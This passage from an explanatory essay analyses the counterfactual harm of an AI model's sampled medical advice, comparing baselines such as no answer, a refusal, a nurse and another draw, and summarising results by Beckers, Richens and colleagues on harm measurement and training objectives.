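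These rates only put bounds on the probability that the man with the clot would have done well without the model's answer. Of the people told to wait, 20 percent do badly. Since 85 percent do well without an answer and only 80 percent do well when told to wait, at least 5 percent of the whole group do badly when told to wait but would have done well without an answer. At most, all 20 percent would have. The probability for him is therefore between 25 percent (5 of the 20) and 100 percent. Assuming that the outcomes with and without the answer are independent would give 85 percent, but that assumption ignores the clot, which he would have had in either case.

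Weaker assumptions can narrow this range. If everyone's chance of doing well is between 5 and 95 percent, whether they are told to wait or told nothing, the range shrinks to between 47.5 and 92.5 percent. Watson and Beckers tried the same kind of assumption on census data about education and income, after hiding people's ages. With the correct limits on everyone's chances, the width of the range for the probability of necessity fell from 0.34 to 0.07. They warn that this gain is optimistic, because the hidden causes in real life are more complex than age alone. They also warn that limits that are too tight can exclude the true answer.

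### Compared with what?

The man's complaint also depends on the baseline. Suppose 88 percent would do well if the model refused to give medical advice and told them to ask a professional, and 92 percent would do well if they spoke to a nurse.

| Baseline | Would do well | Chance that the man would have been fine | Expected harm of deploying the model | Average gain from deploying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
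| No answer | 85% | 25% to 100% | 0.5% to 6.5% | 8.5 points |
| Refusal | 88% | 40% to 100% | 0.8% to 6.5% | 5.5 points |
| Nurse | 92% | 60% to 100% | 1.2% to 6.5% | 1.5 points |
| Another draw | 93.5% | 67.5% to 90% | 1.35% to 2.25% | 0 |

Giving no answer is the closest parallel to withholding treatment. That comparison suits the question of whether the model should exist, but it is a weak standard for a service that people consult instead of a clinic. A refusal is another possible comparison, and one the operator could have programmed. It differs from no answer because it may send people to a doctor.

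Beckers and colleagues illustrate the human baseline with the example of an AI system that reads brain scans. The system is more accurate than doctors overall, but it misses one patient's operable tumor, and the patient dies. The family says that a human would probably have found the tumor. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so we should compare the death only with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the right default and don't try to settle it.

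The hospital's reply is weaker if the system samples its output. A deterministic system could have given only one reading of that scan, but a system that samples might have found the tumor on another draw under the same policy, so the family can make its complaint even under the hospital's own standard.

We also know most about the alternative when the baseline is another draw. In the man's case, a new draw would again have produced the advice to wait 10 percent of the time, and under Beckers's rule the same reply would have led to the same outcome. The other 90 percent of the time, it would have produced the advice to see a doctor, which would have saved between 75 and 100 percent of the people in his position. Multiplying those percentages by 0.9 gives the range in the table.

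When a model's reply is compared with another draw, it does as much good as harm on average, because the two draws are interchangeable. The average harm equals what people would gain on average if the operator drew two replies each time and always passed on the one that was better for that person. In the example, the operator could get 1.35 points of this gain just by sending "see a doctor" whenever either reply gives that advice.

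With any baseline, we have to keep fixed whatever the reply could not have influenced. Richens and colleagues describe an AI assistant that manages Alice's investment. Her return averages $100, with a standard deviation of $100, and the assistant can make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does. Compared with leaving the investment alone, the trade harms nobody. But if we drew the market's result afresh for the case without the trade, the trade would have an expected harm of about $52. The trade does not affect the market, so the market's result should be the same in both cases.

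### One reply and a whole deployment

The man with the clot wants to know about one reply, while the operator has to decide whether to offer the service at all. Compared with giving no answer, the chance that he would have been better off is at least 25 percent, but the expected harm of deploying the model may be as low as half a percent per person. Both figures can be correct. His complaint can stand despite the low expected harm, but it doesn't show that the operator should withdraw the model.

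Rare replies make the difference larger. If a million people a day ask for advice and one reply in a million is disastrous, each person can reasonably ignore the risk, but the operator should expect about one disaster a day. Beckers and colleagues allow us to weight probabilities when we add up harm, because people treat some very small risks as zero, such as the risk of a fatal accident on an ordinary drive. Treating the risk as zero may describe how a user feels about asking a question, but it would be a poor guide for the operator, who would then count the daily disaster as no harm.

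It also matters who bears the harm. Beckers and colleagues propose adding up everyone's harm and adding a penalty α if the average harm to some listed group exceeds the overall average by more than β. A sampler spreads its bad replies at random among people who send the same prompt. A temperature of zero would remove the bad reply in the man's case, but it could also concentrate bad replies on one group, as with the loan decisions.

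An operator might hope to train the harm away by collecting ratings from users. Richens and colleagues prove that this can't work in every environment. They call an action needlessly harmful if another one has at least the same expected utility and less harm. For any training objective that depends only on actions and their outcomes, including user feedback, there is some change in the environment after which the objective favors a needlessly harmful action, even if the system trains again from scratch. (The theorem assumes that outcomes matter enough to the user for no choice of action to settle everything in advance.)

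The proof uses environments that have the same outcome rates for each action but differ in how each action's outcome is coupled with the default's. The objective gives each action the same value in all of these environments, although the harm differs. This is a problem for the link between the reply and the person's health, where hidden facts such as a clot connect the actual outcome to the imagined one. It doesn't arise for the sampler if its draws are ideal, because they are then independent and only one coupling is possible.
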